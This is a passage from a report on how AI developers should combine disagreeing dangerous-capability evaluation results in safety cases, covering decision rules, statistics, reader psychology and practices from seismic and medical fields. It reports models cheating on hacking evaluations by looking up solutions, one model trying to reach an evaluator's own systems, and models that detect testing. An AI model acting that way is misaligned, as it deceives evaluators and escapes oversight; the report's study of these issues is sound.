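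Sometimes the set is enough to decide whether to release. If A's weight in the linear pool is between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of exceeding the threshold is between 31% and 47%, well above the 10% limit. Release would require giving A a weight of at least 0.87, and the developer would then have to explain why B's result deserved so little weight.

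## Should the decision follow the highest score, the pooled score or the whole range?

A developer has to release a model or hold it back even when its evaluators disagree. Following the highest score makes sense if the lower ones come from weak tools or prompts. If the scores differ only by chance, pooling is better, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Following the whole range guards against both weak testing and chance, but it would also block the release of many safe models.

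### The argument for the highest score

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability tests can establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. If a model completes a hacking task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better software or further training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do.

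Their example is an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who averaged 5% and 71% would have got 38%, well below a 55% threshold that the model could clearly exceed.

Apart from luck and mistakes, no evaluator's success rate can exceed the best rate that anyone could get from the model, so the highest rate is the closest to that limit. Adding an evaluator with poor tools lowers the average but doesn't change the highest rate. One sound high result can therefore outweigh several low ones.

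Attackers will also use the best tools they can get. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a hostile state. Evaluators sometimes have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, so their highest score may exceed what an amateur could achieve. A model acting on its own isn't limited by an amateur's skill and might use abilities that no evaluator found.

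Because even the highest score may be too low, some developers set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one such policy a score of 50% for justifying its elicitation. In the policy, the company says it will "seek to equip the model" with suitable tools, but doesn't show that its efforts would match an attacker's.

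### How a high score can mislead

A success sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model used the ability under test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. It can't rely on the models to report their cheating because, when asked, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

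CAISI found that cheating rarely succeeded on most of its own benchmarks, but GPT-5 solved some Cybench tasks by finding human competitors' write-ups online. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a known flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. NIST cites a case in which blocking the website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. If one evaluator blocks internet access and another doesn't, the second may get a higher score only because the model could look up answers.

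Evaluators shouldn't throw these runs away, because an attacker who wants a server offline may not care how the model does it. A model can also do something alarming and still score zero. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service.

Grading mistakes can also inflate the highest score, since it is more likely to come from a lenient grader than a strict one.

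Luck can raise the highest score even if no evaluator makes a mistake. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% and each evaluator makes 10 attempts with the same set-up. Each evaluator has about a 17% chance of getting at least six successes, which would exceed the 55% threshold. With five evaluators, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.834⁵, or about 60%.

| Evaluators | Highest score, on average | Chance it exceeds 55% |
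|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% |
| 3 | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 58% | 60% |
| 10 | 64% | 84% |

More attempts reduce this bias. With 100 attempts each, the highest of five scores would average about 46% and would exceed the threshold less than 1% of the time. The evaluator with the highest score can also repeat the test. If the first score was high by luck, the new score will average 40%, because nobody has selected it for being high. If the first score was high because of better tools, the new score should also be high.

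A developer should therefore act on the highest score if it meets these conditions:

- The evaluator tested the model version and the kind of task that the safety case is about.
- Someone has checked the transcripts for cheating and leaked answers. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and recommends AI tools that help to search the transcripts.
- The score is too high for luck to explain, given the number of evaluators, or it stays high in a fresh run.
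- Likely attackers could get similar results, or the worry is about what the model might do on its own.

Published reports often omit details that a reader would need to check this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the reports it examined gave full details of elicitation.

### The three pairs at the 55% threshold

The next table applies six rules to the invented pairs of intervals. Under the first four, the model passes if the figure in brackets is below 55%. Under the majority rule, it passes if more than half of the evaluators report an upper end below 55%.

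| Rule | Nested | Overlapping | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled upper end, inverse-variance weighting | Pass (49%) | Pass (54%) | Pass (41%) |
| Pooled upper end, random effects | Pass (49%) | Fail (60%) | Fail (88%) |
| Highest best estimate | Pass (40%) | Pass (50%) | Fail (65%) |
| Highest upper end | Fail (70%) | Fail (70%) | Fail (90%) |
| Majority of evaluators | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| More testing before any decision | Wait | Wait | Wait |

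The highest upper end is also the top of the envelope, so a developer who uses the whole range gets the same three failures.

The majority rule doesn't settle any of the pairs, because in each one exactly one evaluator's upper end is below 55%. Since the burden of proof is on the developer, a tie should count as a failure. A third evaluator would break the tie, so whoever chooses that evaluator could decide the outcome.

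More testing would help most with the nested pair. If A increased its total to 100 attempts and still succeeded in 40%, its interval would shrink to 30–50% and the pair would pass under all the other rules. The overlapping pair would probably pass too if the gap was due to luck and both scores moved towards 40%. But if B's set-up has a true success rate of 50%, B would need about 400 attempts to bring the upper end of its interval just below 55%. For the disjoint pair, the evaluators should try each other's set-ups instead of making more attempts with their own.

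Waiting has drawbacks, and it doesn't always produce an answer. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check for cheating. Kaur describes a harder case, in which a model detects that it is being tested and responds with a single strategy. All the results then depend on that strategy, so evaluators can learn only what it reveals about the model, however many of them run tests.

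### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose two evaluators make 100 attempts each and calculate their intervals with the textbook formula. The table shows how often pooling gives the wrong answer and how often following the highest upper end does.

| Situation | Right decision | Wrong when pooling all 200 attempts | Wrong when using the highest upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate is 40%, and both evaluators measure it properly | Release | 1% | 25% |
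| True rate is 65%, but A's weak tools get only 15% | Hold back | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| True rate is 40%, but leaked answers raise B's rate to 65% | Release | 89% | Over 99% |
| True rate is 65%, but both evaluators' weak tools get only 15% | Hold back | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Pooling works well when the evaluators' scores differ only by chance, but it almost always misses a dangerous capability when one evaluator has weak tools. Neither pooling nor taking the highest score corrects for leaked answers or for two weak set-ups, so better elicitation and transcript checks matter at least as much as the choice of rule.

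If three evaluators all properly measure a true rate of 40%, the majority rule would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, compared with 34% for the highest upper end. The rate for the highest upper end rises as evaluators are added, reaching about 75% with ten. But the majority rule would miss a dangerous model whenever two of the three evaluators had weak tools.

Combining the two rules avoids much of this. The developer can pool attempts made with the same set-up, which reduces the effect of luck, and then use the highest upper end among set-ups that differ. The nested and overlapping pairs would pass, at 49% and 54%. Luck is very unlikely to explain the disjoint pair's 50-point gap, so the evaluators' conditions probably differed and the pair would fail. The overlapping pair passes by only one point, assuming the two set-ups are the same and the evaluators' errors are independent.

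Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that over-conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Their warning is about tests of safeguards, but cautious choices can add up in capability testing too. In the example with two evaluators and a true rate of 40%, using the highest upper end holds back the model 25% of the time. If the developer also lowered the threshold to 45% as a safety buffer, that would rise to 97%.

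How much this matters depends on what happens after a false alarm. A developer may still be able to release a model that crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case for a model that already has dangerous capabilities, based on the argument that safeguards keep the risk low enough. A false alarm might therefore delay the release and lead to some extra safeguards, whereas a missed danger could lead to a serious attack.

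If a missed danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the model back when the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 1/(1 + k). A 10% limit, for example, implies that a missed danger is nine times as bad. Under the linear pool, the chance is about 8% for the nested pair, 16% for the overlapping pair and 39% for the disjoint pair, so only the nested pair would pass. If a missed danger were 99 times as bad, the limit would be 1% and all three would fail. The test scores can't determine k, so a company's policy or a regulator has to set it.

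### From one score to the whole argument

A disputed score also affects confidence in the rest of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim in Goemans and colleagues' hacking template that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has seven parts. Three are about how quickly the developer would detect the attack, update the safety case and shut the model down, three are about whether the evidence for those steps is sound, and the last is that the steps together are enough.

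If the claim needs all seven parts and they are independent, overall confidence is the product of the seven probabilities. A more cautious method subtracts the doubt about each part from 100%. With either method, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. When Barrett and colleagues used invented probabilities of 60% to 90% for the parts, the product was about 17%, and the cautious method gave zero.

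Suppose six parts of a similar argument are each at 99.3%, which multiplies to about 95.9%. If evaluators put the seventh anywhere from 90% to 99%, the total ranges from about 86% to 95%.

The three pairs can have a much larger effect. The next table assumes that the seventh part is the claim that the model's success rate is below 55%, and that each evaluator's interval is a credible interval from a bell curve.

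| Pair | Chance the rate is below 55% (A, B) | Confidence in the whole argument (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 84%, 99.8% | 80%, 96% |
| Overlapping | 99%, 69% | 95%, 66% |
| Disjoint | Nearly 100%, 22% | 96%, 21% |

Carrying forward only the linear pool's estimate for the disjoint pair would give about 58%. An executive who saw only that figure would not know that the argument is either fairly strong or very weak, depending on which evaluator is right.

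More work on the other six parts can't make up for this, because the total can't exceed the least certain part. Barrett and colleagues would choose which doubt to investigate first by how likely it is to prove correct, how much resolving it would raise overall confidence, and how much work that would take. Under the method they use, a claim with an unresolved doubt counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it. Unless someone explained the disjoint pair's gap or explicitly accepted the remaining risk, the argument would remain unsupported whatever the pooled estimate was.

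These calculations are only a rough guide. The same team and budget may support several parts, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Every extra part also lowers the total, which can make a more thorough safety case look weaker. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might improve if a developer had separate arguments for the same claim. If an inability argument and a safeguards argument each had a 90% chance of being sound, and their failures were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was sound. Having two arguments would not help if both relied on the same disputed score.

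### Who chooses the evaluators and the results

A developer who controls which scores count can get around any of these rules. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, and the developer hires five evaluators who make 10 attempts each. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, that score will average 42% and fall below the 55% threshold about 90% of the time.

A developer can also game each rule. If the scores are pooled, it can add evaluators with weak tools to lower the result. If the decision follows the majority, it can hire several evaluators who use the same set-up as the one with the lowest score. Under the highest-score rule, it can hire fewer evaluators or give them less time and access. Even an honest developer has a reason to hire fewer, since each additional evaluator raises the chance of a false alarm. If the rule is to keep testing, the developer can stop as soon as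 it gets a result it likes.

Developers are well placed to do these things. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. It found that 68% were internal and that developers funded some of the outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

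None of this proves that any developer has hidden an unwelcome score, but outsiders would struggle to tell if one had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

New American laws leave developers considerable freedom. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that California will officially recognise qualified evaluators without requiring developers to use them. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a licensed organisation.

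Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that evaluators have proposed for their own independence, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. Clymer and colleagues recommend that people who test safeguards own no shares in the developer and earn bonuses for getting past them. Similar bonuses for high capability scores would encourage evaluators to work harder on elicitation, but also to overlook cheating, so someone else would have to check the transcripts.

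The developer could also name the evaluators, the number of attempts and the decision rule before anyone sees a result, and later list every evaluation it commissioned. That would make selective reporting much easier to spot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the reports it examined specified what result would have disproved the report's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

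Someone also has to enforce the rule. The Belfer Center looked for policy responses to 211 findings about possible safety hazards in AI models. It found responses to 40, and only one involved binding action.

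## How do readers combine imprecision and disagreement?

Whatever rule a developer adopts, someone still has to read the evaluators' results and decide how worried to be. In experiments, people treat disagreement as a separate source of uncertainty, and they often see disagreement where a statistician would not, such as when one interval lies inside another with the same midpoint. The participants were members of the public, students and insurers, so applying the results to people who review safety cases requires some extrapolation.

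### Which pair of experts disagrees more?

The psychologist Smithson, whose measures of imprecision and disagreement are described above, tested how people judge both in 2013. He recruited 508 North American adults online and kept the data from the 395 whose answers he considered trustworthy. Participants compared invented forecasts from two pairs of experts. Some read forecasts of the rise in global temperature by 2040, and others read forecasts of the Australian dollar's rise against the US dollar over five years. The topic made no significant difference.

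In each of four comparisons, participants chose which pair of experts agreed more, which was vaguer, and which left them more uncertain about the quantity. The table gives the share who picked pair Y. Smithson plots the last three comparisons on a chart, so the intervals here are the ones that fit the paper's worked examples and its models' predictions.

| | Pair X | Pair Y | Y agrees less | Y is vaguer | Y leaves me more uncertain |
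|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 and 2–6 | 2 and 6 | 84.3% | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 2–6 and 2–6 | 2–6 and 3–5 | 83.8% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 2–6 and 2–6 | 1–7 and 3–5 | 87.6% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 1–5 and 3–7 | 1–7 and 3–5 | 61.5% | 51.9% | 55.2% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of up to 5 points, so participants may have been evenly split on vagueness in comparisons 2 and 4.

Comparison 4 uses this report's overlapping and nested pairs, with every number divided by ten. On this report's scale, the best estimates are 20 points apart in the overlapping pair (10–50% and 30–70%) and identical in the nested pair (10–70% and 30–50%). Even so, 61.5% of participants thought the nested experts agreed less. Smithson, who had not expected this, suggests that some people count a difference in width as a disagreement, so the nested experts seem to differ both in their endpoints and in how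 vague they are.

The larger majorities in comparisons 2 and 3 are weaker evidence than they look. Participants had to choose one pair, and pair X was two identical ranges, so anyone who saw no conflict in either pair would probably still have picked the one whose ranges differed. A forced choice also doesn't measure how much conflict people see. When Smithson doubled the difference in width between the nested ranges, from 2 units in comparison 2 to 4 in comparison 3, the share who saw more conflict in them rose by only 3.8 points, which could be chance.

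Participants did not separate vagueness from disagreement. In comparison 1, 44% said the experts who gave exact but different figures were vaguer than the experts who both gave a range of 2–6. In comparison 4, 81% chose the same pair as both vaguer and in less agreement. Smithson doesn't consider this irrational, since each kind of uncertainty can cause the other.

The pairs in Comparison 2 differ only in one expert's range, which is 2–6 in one pair and 3–5 in the other, yet 58% of participants felt more uncertain about the pair with the narrower range. So if one evaluator narrows its range by running more attempts and the other doesn't, some readers may become less confident even though they have more evidence.

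### A weighted sum

The simplest model of how a reader combines the two kinds of uncertainty is a weighted sum:

S = θA + αC

S is the reader's overall uncertainty, A is imprecision and C is disagreement. The weights θ and α, each between 0 and 1, represent how much the reader minds imprecision and disagreement respectively. If C is the version that compares endpoints (C2 in the earlier table), the totals for this report's three pairs are:

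- **Nested:** 500θ + 100α
- **Overlapping:** 400θ + 100α
- **Disjoint:** 425θ + 650α

A reader who gives both weights their full value of 1 gets 600, 500 and 1,075 for the three pairs, so the disjoint pair is by far the most worrying. A reader who doesn't mind disagreement (α = 0) gets 500, 400 and 425, and finds the nested pair most worrying. The disjoint pair becomes more worrying than the nested one once α is more than about 14% of θ.

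Smithson's data support the general idea that both kinds of uncertainty count. In a regression across all four comparisons, participants tended to feel more uncertain about a pair if they had called it vaguer or said it agreed less, and each judgement had an effect after allowing for the other. Smithson describes the effect of vagueness as nearly twice as large, but this appears to rest on z-values of 12.6 and 6.6, which show how clearly each effect stands out from chance and are only a rough guide to its size. The z-values also don't imply that θ is twice α, because the regression used participants' choices rather than calculated values of A and C.

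A later paper, *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015), assigns the larger z-value to conflict instead. This looks like a mistake, because the regression's other term, agreement, already represents conflict.

None of the five models Smithson tested passed every comparison. Two measured disagreement by midpoints alone, so they wrongly predicted that people would see no disagreement in nested intervals. The other three compared endpoints and did better, but predicted a tie in comparison 4. Adding a penalty for unequal widths fixed that error and improved the fit. However, Smithson chose the penalty after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

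### Turning an interval into a best estimate

A reader may also want a single best estimate from each interval. In the 2015 paper, Smithson compared three ways of getting one, using data from a study of climate reports. People in 24 countries had read sentences containing phrases such as "very likely", then given their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. Smithson removed responses whose estimates were out of order, which left 8,665.

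The midpoint of the range was within 5 percentage points of the person's best estimate 75% of the time, and it did best in each of the study's 25 samples. Two alternatives from theories of betting were that close 60% and 49% of the time. The weaker one treats the width of the range as the share of cases that nobody could classify, and leaves those cases out. For example, a range of 10–70% would represent 100 attempts with 10 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 60 unclear results. The best estimate would then be 10 out of 40, or 25%, compared with a midpoint of 40%.

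This is only indirect evidence about how people read an evaluator's interval, because the participants supplied both the range and the best estimate themselves. If readers do use midpoints, they will misread lopsided intervals. For example, METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours. The midpoint is 22.5 hours, about twice METR's estimate of 11.3 hours.

Participants in the climate study also took probability phrases to mean values closer to 50% than the authors intended. Adding the numerical range to the sentence reduced the error but didn't remove it. In an earlier data set, people agreed less about negative phrases such as "unlikely" than about positive ones. A safety case that calls serious misuse "very unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than intended, and alarm some much more than others.

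None of this shows how people form a single best estimate from two imprecise intervals that conflict. Smithson wrote in 2015 that nobody had studied this.

### The Gajdos–Vergnaud model

The weighted sum describes how uncertain a reader feels, but not what the reader does about it. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2012), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, offer a model of the decision itself. They start with three situations in which two experts estimate the probability of an event:

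- Both experts say 50%.
- One says 25% and the other says 75%.
- Both say "somewhere from 25% to 75%".

If a decision-maker averages the experts' probabilities, one expert saying 25% and another saying 75% gives the same result as both saying 50%. If the decision-maker combines the probabilities into a range instead, the result is the same as if both experts had said 25–75%. Either way, the result doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

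In the Gajdos–Vergnaud model, the decision-maker judges each expert's information separately and combines the results afterwards. A simple version has two steps. Suppose a safety reviewer is worried about a high success rate:

1. **Imprecision.** The reviewer shrinks each interval towards its midpoint and takes the new upper end. If θ is 0, only the midpoint counts. If θ is 1, the interval keeps its full width.
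2. **Disagreement.** The reviewer averages the two upper ends, giving extra weight to the worse one. Its weight is (1 + α)/2, so it counts for half if α is 0 and for everything if α is 1.

For the disjoint pair (0–30% and 40–90%), a reviewer with θ = 0.25 and α = 0.75 lowers evaluator A's upper end from 30% to 18.75% and evaluator B's from 90% to 71.25%. B's result gets a weight of 87.5%, so the weighted average is 0.875 × 71.25 + 0.125 × 18.75, or 64.7%. The reviewer is as worried as if both evaluators had reported exactly 64.7%.

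| Reviewer | Nested | Overlapping | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds imprecision more (θ = 0.75, α = 0.25) | 56.9% | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| Minds disagreement more (θ = 0.25, α = 0.75) | 46.9% | 52.5% | 64.7% |

With a threshold of 55%, the reviewer who minds imprecision more would reject all three pairs, while the other would reject only the disjoint pair. Two cautious people could therefore read the same evidence correctly and still make different decisions.

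The model also helps explain why pooling can hide something that matters to a reader. Suppose one expert says 0% and the other says 100%. The reviewer who minds disagreement more would be as worried as if both had said 87.5%. If both experts instead gave a range of 0–100%, the equivalent figure would be only 62.5%. To match 87.5%, a single pooled range would have to lie entirely above about 67%, which would exclude the first expert's 0%. Gajdos and Vergnaud prove more generally that, for such a reader, a pooled opinion can't always replace the original opinions. They suggest this may be a reason for experts to report their differing opinions.

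They assume that the experts have finished discussing their differences, and that the decision-maker does not trust them any less for disagreeing. Neither assumption is reliable for AI evaluators. Evaluators may still disagree only because nobody has compared the logs, and a reader may reasonably take a large disagreement as a sign that somebody made a mistake.

### Do people prefer imprecision to disagreement?

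Conflict aversion means preferring two experts who agree on a vague answer to two equally credible experts who give precise but conflicting answers. In the Gajdos–Vergnaud model, a reader is conflict-averse if α is greater than θ. In Smithson's comparison 1, 60% of participants felt more uncertain about the two exact figures than about the two identical ranges, which is indirect evidence of conflict aversion.

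The idea that people are averse to conflict between sources comes from *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), which reports three studies. People were markedly averse to conflict when the possible outcome was good, but almost evenly split when it was bad. When a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflict, perhaps because they hoped the more optimistic source was right. Safety cases are about bad outcomes, where the evidence for conflict aversion was weakest.

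Insurers are a closer match for safety reviewers, because they assess possible losses for a living. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and higher still when the uncertainty came from experts who disagreed. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover for floods, earthquakes and fires. These insurers also charged more for uncertain risks than for well-specified ones. Gajdos and Vergnaud say that disagreement between experts tended to raise their prices further, but a later paper that Cabantous co-wrote says the study found no clear difference between disagreement and imprecision.

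The later paper *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) goes against a simple rule that conflict is worse. In its first experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris considered a hypothetical risk of losing €1,000. The researchers used a series of choices to find the certain loss that each student considered as bad as the risk. The table shows the average certain losses when the midpoint probability was 10%.

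| What the two experts said | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said 0–20% | €221 |
| One said 0%, the other said 20% | €102 |

Here the students found conflict much less worrying than imprecision. Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who was certain there was no risk. At a midpoint of 90%, where one expert said 80% and the other 100%, conflict instead seemed slightly worse than imprecision. This also fits their explanation, because the certain expert was now predicting the loss. The result at 90% is the opposite of what Smithson found in 1999 for likely bad outcomes.

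A second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, repeated the result at 10% but found no significant difference at 90%. The students also estimated probabilities directly. When the experts said 80% and 100%, the students' average answer was 91%, only just above the midpoint, so the direct evidence for extra weight is slight. All the losses were hypothetical.

If readers of safety cases do give certainty extra weight, an evaluator who reports 0% could have too much influence. The result may look certain only because the evaluator made few attempts and left out the interval. Smithson cites a related finding by Yaniv and Foster that people tend to prefer narrow intervals that miss the true value to wide ones that contain it.

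Whether people treat conflict differently from imprecision also depends on how they make the choice. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2025), participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, and it made no detectable difference whether the uncertainty came from conflict or imprecision. But when participants chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an equivalent imprecise one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. An earlier poster by the same team, *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (2023), gives an example of such a pair, with chances of "5% or 25%" in the conflicting lottery and "5% to 25%" in the imprecise one.

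Dan and colleagues suggest that people who see a conflict between estimates on its own treat it as a range. A board that reads one safety case might take "15% according to A, 65% according to B" to mean "somewhere from 15% to 65%". A regulator comparing two companies' safety cases might strongly favour the one whose evaluators agreed, even if the evaluators in both cases gave only rough estimates.

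### How readers explain a disagreement

Readers may treat a disagreement as evidence about the experts themselves. In Smithson's 1999 studies, people found conflicting sources less credible than vague ones, whether the outcome was good or bad. He offers two explanations for conflict aversion. Conflict may make people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept a vague answer that both sources give.

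The more recent *Conflictive Uncertainty* similarly distinguishes doubt about the facts from doubt about the credibility of whoever reports them. More testing might settle the facts without restoring the reporters' credibility. If A and B got different scores because they used different token budgets, a reader who doesn't know that may conclude that one of them is incompetent.

People may also become more pessimistic. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which individual outcomes were unclear or disputed. An AI evaluator faces something similar when two graders disagree about whether a run succeeded. Participants were no less averse to imprecision or conflict than people who saw only a summary range. Their more pessimistic forecasts explained part of this aversion, and they did not simply ignore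 the doubtful outcomes.

The background to a disagreement probably matters too. Smithson expects a disagreement to look more striking if both experts analysed the same data than if each collected their own. He also suggests that readers will be influenced by how often the experts have agreed in the past, how well the readers themselves tolerate uncertainty, and whether they already side with one expert. His 2013 experiment tested none of these factors, since participants knew nothing about the experts' data, methods or qualifications.

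### From the experiments to a safety case

A reader's impression is most likely to differ from the statistics for the nested pair. If A's interval is wider only because A made fewer attempts, the nested evidence is more precise overall than the overlapping evidence. Yet 55% of Smithson's participants felt more uncertain about the nested ranges. They weren't necessarily wrong, because nobody had told them why one range was wider.

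The experiment could not have shown whether people's judgments were right. The forecasts were invented, so there was no true value to compare them with, and Smithson asked how uncertain people felt rather than how uncertain they should have been. Similarly, a reviewer's alarm or reassurance at a pair of scores does not show whether the model is dangerous.

Smithson didn't test disjoint ranges. The nearest case is the pair of exact figures in comparison 1, which have no width. Both the weighted sum and the Gajdos–Vergnaud model suggest that most readers would find the disjoint pair the most worrying of the three, but both models have failed some tests.

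The insurers' results are also hard to apply to a board deciding whether to release a model. An insurer who dislikes disagreement can charge a higher premium and still sell the policy, but a board has fewer ways to adjust. If it also dislikes disagreement, it might order more tests, add safeguards, or trust whichever evaluator sounds more certain.

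## How do other safety and science fields report evaluators who disagree?

Other fields have reported conflicting estimates to decision-makers for decades. Earthquake engineers build one distribution that covers every defensible view. Medical reviewers treat imprecision and inconsistency as separate faults, and climate scientists rate the evidence and the agreement separately. European food law requires bodies that disagree to explain why in public. These practices all developed in fields where the thing being measured changes slowly, so only parts of them suit AI evaluators.

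### Two earthquake studies of the same power plants

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how many times a year, on average, the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) funded the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to do this for 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and recommended that the industry run an independent study. The industry study, by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), covered 56 sites, according to NRC's *Issue 194 implications updated probabilistic seismic hazard estimates*.

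*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the mean estimates from two seismic hazard studies differed significantly for most sites, though the medians were much closer. The disagreement caused "considerable consternation" because policy depended on the means.

A single expert can raise the mean far above the median. Suppose five experts estimate that severe shaking will occur 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 times in a million years. The median is 3 and the mean is 20. If the last expert had estimated 5 instead of 90, the median and the mean would both be 3.

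Livermore did have an expert like this. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard, notes that one expert's model could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results, particularly at rock sites. Critics questioned the model because it used western ground-motion data to predict shaking in the east. The standard also suspects EPRI of the opposite fault, understating the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. DOE's *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* (1992) lists other differences:

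| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Where earthquakes start | Experts questioned individually | Teams of geoscientists |
| How hard the ground shakes | A separate set of experts | Models chosen and weighted by the analysts |
| Range of ground-motion models | More models, wider range of opinion | Fewer models |
| Shape of the results | Roughly lognormal | Skewed strongly towards low hazard |

Livermore later questioned its experts again, and Sobel (1994) published revised estimates for all 69 sites. But nobody could fully explain the gap. In 1993 the NRC, the DOE and EPRI therefore set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Some of those involved wanted the committee to settle the old dispute, but it chose to write guidance for future studies. Its main conclusion was that differences between hazard studies come more from how analysts gather and combine experts' views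 than from the earth science.

The committee asked analysts to represent the full range of interpretations that informed specialists could support and to say how much credibility each deserves, rather than expecting experts to agree on one correct interpretation. Practitioners call this the centre (the best-supported values), body (the spread of the bulk of the distribution) and range (the extremes that someone could still defend). The 1997 report defined these by the views of the informed technical community. Later NRC guidance refers to "technically defensible" interpretations, which emphasises the arguments for a view more than how many people hold it.

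For the most complex questions, the procedure works like this:

1. A facilitator assembles a panel. Experts who favour a particular model explain it as its proponents.
2. Each panel member evaluates all the defensible positions, including rivals to their own.
3. Each member then advises the facilitator on a distribution that would represent the technical community as a whole.
4. The facilitator combines this advice, with equal weights if possible. The panel doesn't have to reach a consensus.

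Independent reviewers follow the work from the start, because a flawed procedure is hard to detect afterwards. The reader gets a family of weighted hazard curves, with their mean and percentiles. The committee's reporting guidance also covers comparisons with other studies and how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. Those details help a reader distinguish disagreement from imprecision.

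The committee defined four levels of study, which a later NRC document describes as increasing in complexity and cost. A single analyst or small team can do the first three, and only the fourth requires a panel. The committee wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years, which helps justify the expense. The National Research Council's review (*Summary and Conclusions*, National Academies Press) praised the committee's "substantial contributions" but noted that its report focused mainly on handling expert opinion, with much less on calculating the hazard from the inputs.

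A full panel would take too long for an AI model that its developer may replace within months. A small team could still separate the roles, so that evaluators A and B defend their own methods and someone else decides what the two results mean together.

The treatment of outliers is riskier to copy. The committee's sponsors wanted to be able to give less weight to a persistent outlier, so that one expert could not dominate the final hazard estimate. In capability testing, the outlier may be the only evaluator whose tools work. Unlike a seismologist's estimate, that evaluator's result can often be checked before anyone decides how much weight to give it.

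### Separate marks for imprecision and inconsistency

The World Health Organization and many other bodies that write treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate how certain medical evidence is. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome, such as deaths or strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons: bias in the studies, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and missing publications.

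Guyatt and colleagues, who helped to develop GRADE, set out the criteria for imprecision and inconsistency in two guidance papers in 2011.

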